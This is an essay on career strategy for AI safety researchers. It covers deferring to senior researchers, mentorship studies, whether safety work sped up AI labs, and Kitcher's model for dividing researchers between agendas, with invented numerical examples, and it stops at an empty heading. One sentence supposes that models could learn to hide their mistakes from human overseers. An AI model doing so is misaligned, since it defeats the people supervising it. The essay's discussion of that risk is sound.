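# Choosing a research agenda and judging the net effect of one's own career in AI safety

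## What has to be decided, and the terms needed

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, especially the very capable systems that may come. Researchers study how to train systems to behave as their developers intend, how to test whether they do, and how companies and governments should handle them. People in the field have to choose what to work on and, at some point, judge whether their work helped. Both are hard because a result that makes an AI system safer can also make it more useful, and so lead to more powerful systems sooner.

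In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher has just finished a degree in machine learning, and a well-known senior researcher offers her a place on his project. He wants to train AI models to find mistakes in other models' work, so that people can keep supervising systems whose output they cannot check unaided. She would work on a model that finds errors in computer code. She finds his case for the plan persuasive, though she could not defend it against a determined critic. She has also heard from people she respects that earlier safety researchers' work sped up the development of the systems they were worried about. A company could plainly sell a model that finds errors in code.

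This leaves her with three questions. Should she follow him, given that he knows far more than she does but may still be wrong? If the project turns out badly, when should that change how she picks the next one, and when is it just bad luck? And how much of the outcome would be due to her, when the project has a dozen contributors and rivals are pursuing the same idea?

### Why the choice is hard in this field

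There are not many people to learn from. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. These figures are rough, because the author guessed each organisation's number from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that earlier years' totals had risen with revision and suggested that the true number might be 50% higher, or even double. The field would still be small at twice the size, and it is scattered. More than half of the seventy technical organisations listed have five people or fewer, and several are named after the professor who runs them. Joining a group like that almost amounts to taking up its leader's agenda.

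Training programmes have the same effect. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a large programme, has by its own count supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with a little more than 100 mentors. Each of its streams has one or more mentors who share a research agenda. Applicants rank the streams, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS matches the two lists. A fellow then works out a project, usually with the mentor, in the first weeks of the twelve-week programme. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Admission to the extension depends partly on the mentor's endorsement and partly on a double-blind review of the fellow's work.

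A newcomer commits herself to an agenda when she applies, often before she has done any research in the area, and by the time she can judge it for herself, she wants its author's support. This makes the first choice hard to change, although MATS expects fellows in its extension to work with a good deal of autonomy. Three quarters of those who went through the programme before 2026 now work in the field. Turning down an offer is also risky, because applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

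An experiment on a language model can give its result within days, so our researcher would soon know whether her code-checker catches errors, but not whether catching them made the world safer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the future into cases where safety turns out to be easy, hard but feasible, or impossible, and warns that the impossible case might look like the easy one until someone builds very powerful systems. If that is right, she could see years of well-behaved models even if the methods are going to fail, and the evidence she most needs may arrive after she has made the decisions that depend on it.

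Finally, many of the jobs are at the companies that build the AI systems. MATS has counted more than 200 former fellows at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as government bodies and non-profits, and the description of one summer 2026 MATS stream lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the places its people go on to work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must go into industry to work on state-of-the-art models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics. A former OpenAI employee told the same publication that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people would take on. A researcher at one of these companies is helping an organisation whose main product is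 the thing she worries about, and she may hear less than she should about how the work is going.

### What the newcomer has heard

The technique most often named in these stories is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but unreliable at doing what someone asks. In the usual form of RLHF, developers have the model write several answers to the same request, and people pick the better ones. A second model learns from these choices to predict how highly a person would rate any given answer. The first model then writes many more answers, the second scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the first so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The resulting model follows instructions, declines harmful requests more often, and is a much better product.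 One weakness is that the procedure rewards what people approve of, which is not always what is true or safe. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that this general kind of feedback training can shift what a model tends to produce but is unlikely to be very robust, since it corrects the model only at scattered points. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research but acknowledges that people in the field dispute this. There is also disagreement about whether the technique did more good than harm.

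*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes the larger charge that safety activity contributed, "to varying extents", to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Documents from the founders directly support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the evidence for DeepMind is weaker.

Anthropic is the clearest example of safety work that might also do harm. Its founders wrote that they started the company because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and they were not confident it would go well. They believed that the necessary safety research had to be done on the most advanced models, which required an institution able to work with them. Several founders had earlier worked out the "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computation and data. The team had also led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic describes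 as arguably the first modern large language model. Anthropic called it a "difficult trade-off" that research done for safety might speed the release of dangerous technology.

The evidence for OpenAI is in emails written at the time. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails released through a lawsuit and by the company. In November, in an email OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. When the organisation was announced that December, OpenAI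 (2015) gave among its reasons the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".

The emails of 2015 show that safety was a real motive for founding OpenAI, though one among several. Altman was courting Musk, who was known for his fear of AI, and may have pitched the idea to suit him. Rivalry with Google was another motive, and lawyers at the 2026 trial disputed how much safety had mattered to Musk, as Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reported. Musk testified that he had long been alarmed about AI, and traced OpenAI's founding to a discussion in which Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist" for ranking humanity's survival above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But he was suing the company when he said so, and the jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) recorded. The emails are better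 evidence than the testimony because nobody had a case to win when they were written.

Legg was the DeepMind founder most visibly concerned about AI risk when the company began in 2010. TIME's profile of him says that he has been preoccupied for more than two decades with how soon human-level AI might come, and that he habitually raised its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. He later led the company's technical safety team. In 2011 he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", a remark that NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported after Google bought the company. Yet the founders' stated mission was to build general AI and use it to solve humanity's problems. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Peter Thiel put up £1.4m of the first £2m, and he had said in 2009 that he feared a long wait for the technology more than a robot uprising.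 Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, has said in remarks carried by the Oxford Martin School that DeepMind chose Google's offer partly because it included a promised ethics and safety board, but this concerns the 2014 sale and tells us little about the founding.

The newcomer has heard something true, but it does not follow that the people who worried about AI made it more dangerous. Altman's first email already contains the defence that, if Google would have built AI anyway, the relevant comparison is with a world in which Google built it alone. To say whether he was right, we have to specify what we are comparing with what, and we need a few terms to do that.

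### Terms

A *research agenda* is a set of linked research questions, with an argument for why answering them would help. The senior researcher's questions are whether models can find one another's mistakes and whether people can tell when a model has done so. He argues that human supervision will otherwise break down as models improve.

A *portfolio* is the way a person or a whole field divides effort among several agendas. Anthropic uses the word for its own plan, which combines work on making AI systems safe with work on proving that they are unsafe, in case making them safe isn't feasible.

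The *net effect* of a piece of work is all its good and bad consequences, compared with what would have happened without it. If the code-checker helps people catch a dangerous flaw but also leads to stronger coding systems six months sooner, its net effect includes both.

A person's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had that person not acted. If a project would otherwise have taken on an equally able applicant, the new hire's counterfactual impact on the project is close to zero, however much good or harm the project does.

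A *policy* is a person's standing rule for choosing projects and employers, such as "I will not work where my employer can stop me publishing bad news about its models." Turning down a job with such an employer because the pay is poor is a single choice, not a policy.

People who argue about the effects of safety work often misunderstand each other because one means the effect a person could reasonably have predicted and the other means the effect that came about. The *expected effect* is an estimate made beforehand by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the code-checking project has a 70% chance of making AI safer, which does 10 units of good, and a 30% chance of merely hastening more powerful systems, which does 15 units of harm. The expected effect is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or +2.5, and on those figures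 she should join unless she has a better option. The *realised effect* is the value of the outcome that occurs, judged afterwards. If the project merely hastens more powerful systems, the realised effect is −15, but joining was still a good choice on the information she had, provided that she had taken reasonable care over the numbers.

That proviso matters because people can ignore information they could easily have obtained. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer. Whether or not that was a good answer, the risk was part of the expected effect from then on, and none of OpenAI's leaders could later call it unforeseeable.

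Despite its name, the realised effect is also an estimate, though usually a better one than the newcomer had at the start. She can observe what happened after she accepted the offer, but not what would have happened if she had turned it down.

It also helps to distinguish the *sign* of an effect (whether it is good or bad on balance) from its *size*, because one can be sure of either and in doubt about the other. Most people would agree that the founding of OpenAI had a large effect, but they disagree sharply over whether it was a good one. Repairing a small fault in a little-used safety test is almost certainly good and almost certainly minor. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that work on AI safety is high-impact, but he says in a remark quoted in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that he has to live with the possibility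 that his own ultimate impact will be negative. The list tentatively puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%".

A probability of that kind covers only the sign of the effect, not its size, so it is not enough to choose by. If the harm from the bad outcome in the invented project rises from 15 to 25, the chance that the project helps is still 70%, but its expected effect is now 7 − 7.5, or −0.5, and she should turn it down.

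## How far to follow a senior researcher's agenda

The newcomer needs probabilities to work out an expected effect, and she has no good way of producing them herself. If she joins the code-checking project believing it has a 70% chance of making AI safer, she probably got that figure, or the optimism behind it, from the man who runs it. Before she can estimate anything, she has to decide how much of his judgement to adopt.

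### What she would be taking on trust

Suppose a junior researcher believes that human supervision will break down as models improve, because the senior researcher says so and he is more likely than she is to be right. She is deferring to him about a fact. If she also agrees to start with short programs because it is his project, though she would rather start with long ones, she is accepting his authority over her work. She can do that while thinking he is wrong.

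Accepting a senior researcher's authority over a project is defensible, because someone has to settle the design, and a dozen contributors who each insist on being convinced first will not finish the project. A leader who is reluctant to give instructions may instead press people to share his opinions, and then they lose their independent view as well as their time. The risk for a newcomer is that she confuses following his decisions with agreeing with them. She adopts an assumption for the sake of the project, builds on it for a year, and finds that she believes it, although nobody has given her new evidence. It helps to tell the leader, "I'll do it your way, but the other way looks better to me." He may just say "fine", or he may realise that she is missing a reason she needs to do the job well.

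When a junior researcher defers to a senior one about facts, it matters which facts. The senior researcher may be excellent at designing experiments and a poor judge of whether they are worth doing. Others can assess his research skill within months by rerunning his experiments and checking whether his code works. Strategy is about which problems will turn out to be decisive, what companies will do with the results and how much time is left. These questions take years to settle, if they are ever settled, so a reputation for good strategy usually rests on something else, often on the research.

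In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between specialists who disagree. He defined an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. Having fewer false beliefs than most people is not enough. By that standard, a field can have a best strategist without having any expert strategists, and AI safety may well be such a field.

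### The case for following while junior, and its limits

In *FAQ*, a page of advice for people entering the field, Shah (2021) distinguishes research leads, who set agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose. He thinks junior people should generally defer to their adviser when choosing projects, and gain conviction over time. He very rarely sees a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's, but sees it more often from the fourth year on. He has also guessed that over 95% of the students entering Berkeley's very selective AI doctorate arrive with bad ideas. He gives plausible reasons for this guess: beginners don't know the existing work, often misunderstand what the field is trying to do, and haven't run enough experiments to sense what will succeed.

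How closely to follow an adviser's suggestion depends on how much time the adviser will spend helping. In one of Shah's examples, an expert called Alice tells a beginner called Bob that he should probably work on robustness, which means making neural networks behave properly when their inputs are unusual or hostile. Bob should then think about how a solution would reduce the risk from AI. If he concludes that preventing systems from having large side effects is more valuable, he should work on that. Alice's choice is probably not fifty times as valuable as his, and presumably he will get much further with work whose purpose he understands. Alice gave Bob five minutes and will not be there to correct his mistakes. The newcomer's senior researcher is offering to supervise her for a year or more, so she has more reason to follow his suggestion than Bob has to follow Alice's.

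People sometimes manage without a mentor. In *AGI safety career advice*, the researcher Richard Ngo encourages those who are excited to try, but advises them to pick research with fast feedback. That makes sense, because without a mentor they have to learn from their results what to correct. A beginner can also use a senior researcher's taste and still make the final choice herself, by writing down ten project ideas and asking someone experienced to pick the best few. If she presents only her favourite, she will probably get polite interest and learn very little.

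The case against following starts from a gap in the argument about bad ideas. Most people who have finished a doctorate probably do think that their early ideas were worse than their later ones, but it doesn't follow that they should have deferred more, because they are judging those ideas by a taste that the training gave them. One critic of the advice to defer gives the example of quantum physics, where for decades supervisors steered students away from asking what the theory meant and towards difficult calculations. He suspects that by their fourth year many students would have called their old questions foolish, although some of those questions later became part of the foundations of quantum computing. The example relies on hindsight, and Shah didn't find it persuasive, but it shows why a survey of graduates could not settle whether students should defer more.

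AI safety has few agreed standards of progress, unlike physics. A newcomer may arrive with a question that nobody is expert in, find a supervisor who is expert in a related one, and end up working on that instead. Deferring may also be wrong for the rare beginner whose early instincts are right. Geoffrey Hinton, who backed neural networks long before most of his colleagues did, reportedly told beginners to trust their intuitions, reasoning that people with bad ones won't become good researchers anyway. But we hear this from Hinton because his intuitions paid off, and people who trusted bad ones don't get asked for advice. Still, if every beginner defers, the field may lose a few people it badly needs, even though deferring was right for nearly everyone who did it.

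*Dangers of deference* (TsviBT, 2022) raises an objection that applies even when the senior researcher is right. Someone who borrows a conclusion without the detailed reasoning behind it can't tell how new evidence should change it. Suppose the newcomer reads that models have started to write programs too long for any human to follow. This might make the code-checker more urgent, or it might mean that people could no longer tell whether the checker was right. The senior researcher could probably work out which. The newcomer, who has only his conclusion, has to ask him, and after a while she may stop reading such news, since he will decide what it means.

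These objections are stronger against deferring for long than against deferring at the start. If nobody in the field has good strategic judgement, the newcomer has reason to doubt the senior researcher's judgement but no reason to prefer her own. She can reasonably let him choose her first project and teach her how to do it, while keeping in mind that she has not yet examined his view of what will save the world.

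### Studies of students and their mentors

Researchers have collected a good deal of data on how scientists fare after working closely with eminent people, but none of it is about AI safety. Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who began publishing between 1980 and 1998. They defined top scientists as the 5% most cited in their discipline in a given year. They asked whether junior researchers who published with a top scientist in their first three years were more likely to be top scientists themselves in their twentieth. Among juniors who were not in the top tenth for papers, citations or the prestige of their institutions, 27.2% of those with a top coauthor were top scientists in that year, against 15.7% of those without. For juniors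 who were in the top tenth on all three, having a top coauthor made no difference.

A talented student is more likely to find an eminent coauthor, so Li and colleagues also paired researchers who had few early citations and similar prestige, output and citations in their first three years. Only one researcher in each pair had published with a top scientist. There were 468 pairs in cell biology, 1,443 in chemistry, 1,602 in neuroscience and 1,362 in physics. In every discipline, the group with a top coauthor collected more citations over twenty years. In physics, that group averaged 394 citations, compared with 288 for the other.

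The pairs may still differ in ways the data don't record, since a professor who interviews two students with identical publication lists can often tell which is better. Li and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, though they think the collaboration itself is the likelier explanation. In a regression that controlled for the same three measures, having a top coauthor raised the odds of becoming a top scientist by only 14 to 19%, depending on the discipline. The sample also includes only people who were still publishing after twenty years, so it would miss any students who left research because of working with a famous scientist.

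*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) reports that over 95% of prominent researchers across several fields had at least one of four early advantages, which include publishing with other prominent researchers. But the study started from people who had already succeeded, so it can't show how many obscure scientists had the same advantages.

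None of this shows whether the newcomer should stay on her mentor's topics once she has joined him. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) come closer to answering that in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. They collected records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with over a million papers published between 1960 and 2017. They then grouped mentors who matched on eleven measures, such as citations, productivity, university rank and number of students, up to the year one of them first won a prize. If good students choose mentors by reputation, the matched mentors should have attracted equally good students. The prizewinners' students who graduated before the prize had their first jobs at universities of about the same rank as the other mentors' students did.

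For about ten years after graduation, future prizewinners' students did slightly worse than other students, with 28 citations a year against 37, but then they overtook them. After adjusting for other factors, Ma and colleagues estimate that a future prizewinner's student had about twice the odds of winning a scientific prize. They suggest that such mentors pass on unwritten skills, such as how to pick a problem.

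They also found that students did better when they worked on topics their mentors had not studied and published only a small share of their papers with those mentors. The size of the second effect is unclear because the article's text and regression table disagree. If a student published everything with the mentor instead of nothing, the log odds of a prize would fall by 1.5 according to the text, which would cut the odds to less than a quarter, or by about 2.8 according to the table, which would cut them to roughly a sixteenth.

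This evidence is weaker than the evidence about prizewinning mentors. Ma and colleagues matched the mentors, but they did not match students who left their mentor's topics with students who stayed. They only included choice of topic as a variable in the regression. Bold or gifted students may be more likely to leave, and they might have done well anyway. Causation can also run the other way, because people with long, successful careers pick up new subjects and coauthors, which shrinks the adviser's share of their papers even if they never decided to become independent.

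In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied over 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They measured how far each student's topics were from the mentor's, based on which papers other scientists cited together. Long-term citations were highest for students at a moderate distance and lower for those who were closer or further away. Ma and colleagues fitted a single straight-line effect for distance, so their regressions could not have detected a peak in the middle. The most cited students often began in one of the mentor's secondary subjects and later moved on to their own. Publishing too much with the mentor was associated with lower impact, and publishing with the mentor's other collaborators was associated with higher impact. Again, every scientist in the data had published at least twenty papers, so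 those who struck out early and failed are mostly missing.

*The independence paradox* shares one author with each of the two earlier studies, which is a reason not to count the three as fully separate evidence. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018) similarly reports that trainees who combined the work of mentors with distinct expertise were more likely to stay in research.

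A newcomer probably benefits from working with a very good scientist early on, but probably not from staying on his topics permanently. However, these studies all measure success by citations, prizes or staying employed, and a safety researcher could have all of them while making the world more dangerous. The inventors of a widely used training method will be cited often whether or not the method did more good than harm. The studies can therefore help her choose a mentor to learn from, but they are almost no help in judging whether his agenda is right.

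### Deferring to Yudkowsky

AI safety has at least one well-documented case of researchers following a senior figure on strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, and many people came to the subject through him. In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), TsviBT describes his own choice to work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked him in 2016 why he was doing this, he said that a better theory would show what kinds of agent are possible and so how to set an AI's values. He still thinks that explanation is true and useful, but he now wishes he had first said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

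He believes the whole group made a similar mistake by putting too much into technical research and too little into persuading society not to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do). He blames deference, though he tentatively calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker the subject had. He suggests people could have avoided the failure while still deferring, if they had admitted they were doing it. A critic who hears "I think X because Yudkowsky thinks X" can go and argue with Yudkowsky, but has nobody in particular to argue with if everyone claims to have worked it out alone. He sees the same problem in the widespread belief that AGI is less than ten years away, which he suspects fewer people have thought through than it seems.

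Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on these questions, replied that the example was strange because Yudkowsky's strategic errors were visible at the time. By his account, Yudkowsky tried to win by building safe AI first and did not worry enough that this would inspire others to race. He thought a small team could win despite the extra burden of safety. He underestimated how long the problems would take, including decision theory, which is still far from solved. He focused on takeover by misaligned AI and neglected other dangers. He also wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and he did not discourage them. Wei Dai said he had argued against these mistakes in posts and comments when they were made. He thought anyone planning to spend a whole career on AI risk could have become expert on such questions before choosing a direction.

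TsviBT answered that each of them would take a career, and was certainly beyond "a kid starting to think about how to help". Between 2016 and 2019, he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Still, nobody can investigate everything, and people can choose only which questions to look into themselves and in what order. Since some deference was unavoidable, he wanted to reduce the damage it did.

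Wei Dai then distinguished explaining the strategic background to a problem from picking the right direction. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background, but that people had wrongly trusted him to pick the direction. TsviBT regarded skill at the first as strong evidence of skill at the second, and added that someone can be both the best available and overrated. He also credited Yudkowsky with creating much of whatever chance there now is of persuading society, by building a community that cares about the issue. Another commenter doubted that the community had done good on balance, since it may have drawn young people into building AI. Wei Dai later conceded that he had partly misunderstood the post, but he still wanted to know why TsviBT had deferred, and asked whether working for an organisation Yudkowsky founded had influenced him. TsviBT said that being paid had made him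 feel more obliged to think for himself. He then banned Wei Dai from commenting on his posts, accusing him of careless reading, and later withdrew the accusation.

TsviBT and Wei Dai were partly talking past each other, because admitting to deference and deferring less solve different problems. If TsviBT had said in 2016 that he was mostly following Yudkowsky, his listeners would have had a better idea of how much support decision theory had. But he would still have spent those years on decision theory. For someone deciding how to spend her career, Wei Dai's advice to defer less matters more.

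TsviBT is surely right that a beginner could not have settled whether a small team could build safe AI first. But she could have noticed that the plan depended on this, and asked why nobody was discussing how rivals would respond. Doing so would have taken an afternoon and required no mathematics. It is less clear whether she would have known what to do next. Wei Dai's objections were public, but so were those of many critics who thought the whole subject silly, and in 2016 a newcomer would have had trouble telling which critics to listen to.

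It is also not obvious that deference explains the neglect of persuasion. In the answer TsviBT wishes he had given, two of the three reasons are that the work was interesting and that he knew mathematics. A group of mostly similar people might have chosen technical research whatever Yudkowsky told them.

### Five endorsements that may be one

Part of the problem with undeclared deference is that it can make endorsements look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newcomer thinks an agenda has a one in five chance of being promising, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a knowledgeable person is twice as likely to endorse a promising agenda as an unpromising one. If the endorsers made up their minds separately, each endorsement doubles the odds. After five, the odds are 32 to 4, or 8 to 1, and she should be 89% confident.

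If four of the five never looked into the agenda and are repeating the fifth, she has heard one independent opinion. The odds double once, to 2 to 4, and her confidence should be 33%. It should be 50% if two of the five checked for themselves, and 67% if three did. She hears the same five sentences in every case. She should expect some copying in a field of a thousand or so people, many of whom trained under the same few mentors.

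Goldman used the same idea against the advice to side with the view that more experts hold. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that agreement can sometimes add evidence even when it isn't independent. He has a point, because followers can be selective about which opinions they repeat. Suppose each of the four, deciding separately, would have repeated the endorsement with 90% probability if the agenda was promising but only 60% if it wasn't. Each repetition then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and her confidence rises from 33% to about 72%. If the probabilities are 95% and 90%, it rises only to about 38%. So when someone recommends an agenda, she should ask where their opinion came from and what would have led them to reject the agenda.

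### A procedure for deferring

The newcomer can now make her deference explicit before she accepts the offer.

She starts by writing down whom she is deferring to and on what. People often defer without noticing. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, TsviBT's follow-up of November 2025, lists some signs, such as being unable to recall the arguments for a belief, having no idea what would change one's mind, or feeling nervous about saying the opposite. Her list might say that she is relying on the senior researcher for the claims that human supervision will fail and that models can help to repair it. She has her own opinion, from her degree, on whether anyone can build the code-checker. When friends ask why she is joining, she should say that it is mainly because he thinks the work is important, and then give the best argument she knows. She should also ask him where he got his view, since he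 may have taken it from somebody else.

Next she looks for the most capable person who disagrees with him, because Goldman's five tests are for choosing between rival experts.

1. How good are the arguments on each side? She may not be able to judge the premises, but she can see whether he answers the critic's main objection or talks about something else.
2. Which side do other experts take? Here she should count independent opinions, for the reason just given.
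3. What do people who are in a position to assess the experts think of them? Degrees, prizes and grants come under this heading. In AI safety they mostly certify research skill, and tell her little about strategy.
4. What interests or biases might affect each of them? If his employer could sell the code-checker, that is a reason for caution. The critic may be competing with him for funding.
5. What is each one's track record? She should look for predictions with dates attached, for instance about what models would be able to do by a certain year, because events have already settled some of them.

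Some philosophers doubt that this sort of exercise helps a layperson much, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem altogether. The newcomer is better placed than the laypeople discussed in that debate. She intends to become an expert, and Goldman deliberately set aside novices who do. She also knows some machine learning already, so on some questions she can judge the senior researcher as scientists judge their colleagues, by comparing his claims with what she knows.

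This is why a spot check is worthwhile. She picks one claim that his argument depends on and that she can test thoroughly in a week or two, such as that experienced programmers miss a certain kind of error. She should choose the claim herself, because he will naturally offer the one he is surest of. She learns more if the claim is wrong than if it is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful researcher gets such a claim wrong 5% of the time and a careless one 40%, and that she starts out thinking he is equally likely to be either. If the claim is wrong, the odds are 8 to 1 that he is careless. If it is right, her confidence that he is careful rises only from 50% to about 61%, and even a careful researcher can be wrong about strategy.

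Before she starts, she writes down what would make her stop deferring. TsviBT's examples don't require her to master the subject. The expert may have made visible errors on points that matter to his case, or his earlier arguments may have sounded plausible and turned out to be wrong. She could add that he has twice failed to answer the critic she found. TsviBT describes the relationship as "stewardship, not authority", meaning that she has lent out her judgement, remains responsible for it and can take it back. She needs the conditions in writing because any reason to doubt him will be unwelcome once she depends on his support. If one of the conditions comes true, she can stay on the project and accept his authority over the work while she makes up her own mind about the agenda.

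Finally, she sets dates, perhaps six months after she begins and then once a year, to try making the case for the agenda to someone hostile to it without mentioning him. If she can, she is no longer deferring to him on that point. If she still can't after two years, she should either take a few weeks to study the question or accept that she is assisting with an agenda she can't defend herself, and say so when people ask what she thinks of it.

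## Choosing where one more researcher helps most

Suppose the newcomer has made her checks and believes, with good reason, that the senior researcher's agenda is the most promising in the field. Whether she should join it depends on how much one more person would add, because other people share her belief and some of them are already working on it. She may add less to a very good agenda with forty people on it than to a decent one with two.

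### Kitcher's chemists

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a fictional community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, and since they are all rational, they all use photographs. But they could find this molecule's structure only by building models, so they never find it.

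Kitcher gives each method a function for the chance that it produces the answer when n people use it. In the simpler of his two versions this chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's intrinsic prospects, meaning its chance of success with unlimited labour, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. The first few people add a lot, and each later one adds less. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work, so the community's overall chance is the sum of the two. At the best split, moving one more person either way gains nothing, which means that p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n)), where N is the total number of people and n the number on the better method. Taking logarithms gives

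n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Some people should therefore use the worse method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This happens when there are many people, the methods respond quickly to effort, or their prospects are not too far apart.

The newcomer can agree with the senior researcher about which method is better and still work on another. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that pursuing a theory you think is inferior starts to look rational only once you consider what your colleagues are doing.

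### Ten researchers and two agendas

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Agenda A is the senior researcher's. Agenda B is to prove mathematically that software written by AI does what it should, so that nobody has to trust a model to find the errors. With n researchers, A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − 0.8^n) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.8^n). These are Kitcher's functions with k at about 0.22, except that the agendas succeed or fail independently, so both may succeed. Ten researchers are available.

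| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 44.6% | 0% | 44.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 43.3% | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 41.6% | 10.8% | 47.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 48.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 36.9% | 17.7% | 48.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 33.6% | 20.2% | 47.0% |

Agenda A is better than B for a team of any size, but the best split still puts three people on B. If nine people are already on A and none on B, the chance of success is 43.3%. A tenth person would raise it by 1.3 percentage points by joining A, or by 3.4 by starting B. Even with only four people on A, a fifth would do slightly more good on B.

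The newcomer doesn't need to know whether B's prospects are really 0.3. With nine people on A, whose prospects are 0.5, starting B is the better choice as long as its prospects are above about 0.12. It also doesn't matter much if others have the same idea, because six newcomers in a row could join B before a seventh would do more good on A.

The calculation rests on assumptions that suit chemistry better than AI safety. Kitcher supposes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, which people working on AI safety often can't. The example also treats a second success as worthless. If a second safety method is worth as much as the first, perhaps because the first may fail, the best split becomes six and four. Finally, the example treats every success as good, which someone who has heard the complaints about RLHF may not accept.

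### When the tenth person should join the nine

Kitcher notes that he left out differences in talent, among other things. Suppose the newcomer would do the work of several ordinary researchers on A but only one on B. With nine people already on A, she would have to do the work of a little more than three ordinary researchers there for A to be the better choice, because most of what A can achieve is already likely to happen. Even an unlimited number of extra people would add only 6.7 points.

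The newcomer needs less of an advantage at A to justify choosing it if she is also bad at B. She has a degree in machine learning and may have little patience for proofs. If she is worth two ordinary researchers on A and half of one on B, she adds 2.4 points on A and 1.8 on B, and should accept the senior researcher's offer. It is easy to believe that one is twice as good as others, so she should look for evidence, for example by spending a month on each kind of work.

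The particular job matters as much as the agenda. In an essay on whether to do a doctorate, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write that the best option on one career path is usually much better than the median option on another. For instance, an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a doctorate at a weak department where nobody works on safety. So the newcomer should compare the offer she has on A with the position she could get on B. If B would mean working alone and unsupervised, she may contribute much less than one ordinary researcher there, at least for the first year or two.

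The other reason to join the nine is that the two agendas might fail together. The 0.5 and 0.3 in the formulas can be read as the chances that each approach is workable at all. Instead of proofs, B could have two models argue about a program in front of a human judge. If models learn to hide their mistakes from people, that could ruin both agendas. In the extreme case, where B is workable only if A is, the tenth person adds 0.8 points on B and 1.3 on A, and the best split puts all ten on A.

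But this happens only when the overlap is very large. If the agendas are independent, A is workable in half the cases in which B is. B is still the better choice for the tenth person until that proportion reaches about nine in ten. If B is workable only when A is not, as with Kitcher's two methods, she adds 6 points by choosing B. It is therefore worth looking for an agenda that would still work if A's main assumption failed, even if that agenda is unlikely to succeed.

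In *The simple economics of research portfolios*, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin argue that in research generally, society tends to gain from running several projects on one problem, because nobody knows which will work. When the projects' risks are highly correlated, their successes are likely to duplicate one another. They make an exception for increasing returns, where concentrated effort achieves more.

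Kitcher's second version of the function covers a case of this kind. Progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and slows again as the method nears its limit. One person who starts such an agenda alone may achieve almost nothing. Kitcher suggests that several people move at once, and notes that a laboratory head can help by bringing graduate students along. A newcomer has no students to bring, so she should find two or three others to join her before she starts work on an empty agenda like this. If she can't, she has a good reason to stay with A.

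### Whether rewards will fill the gaps

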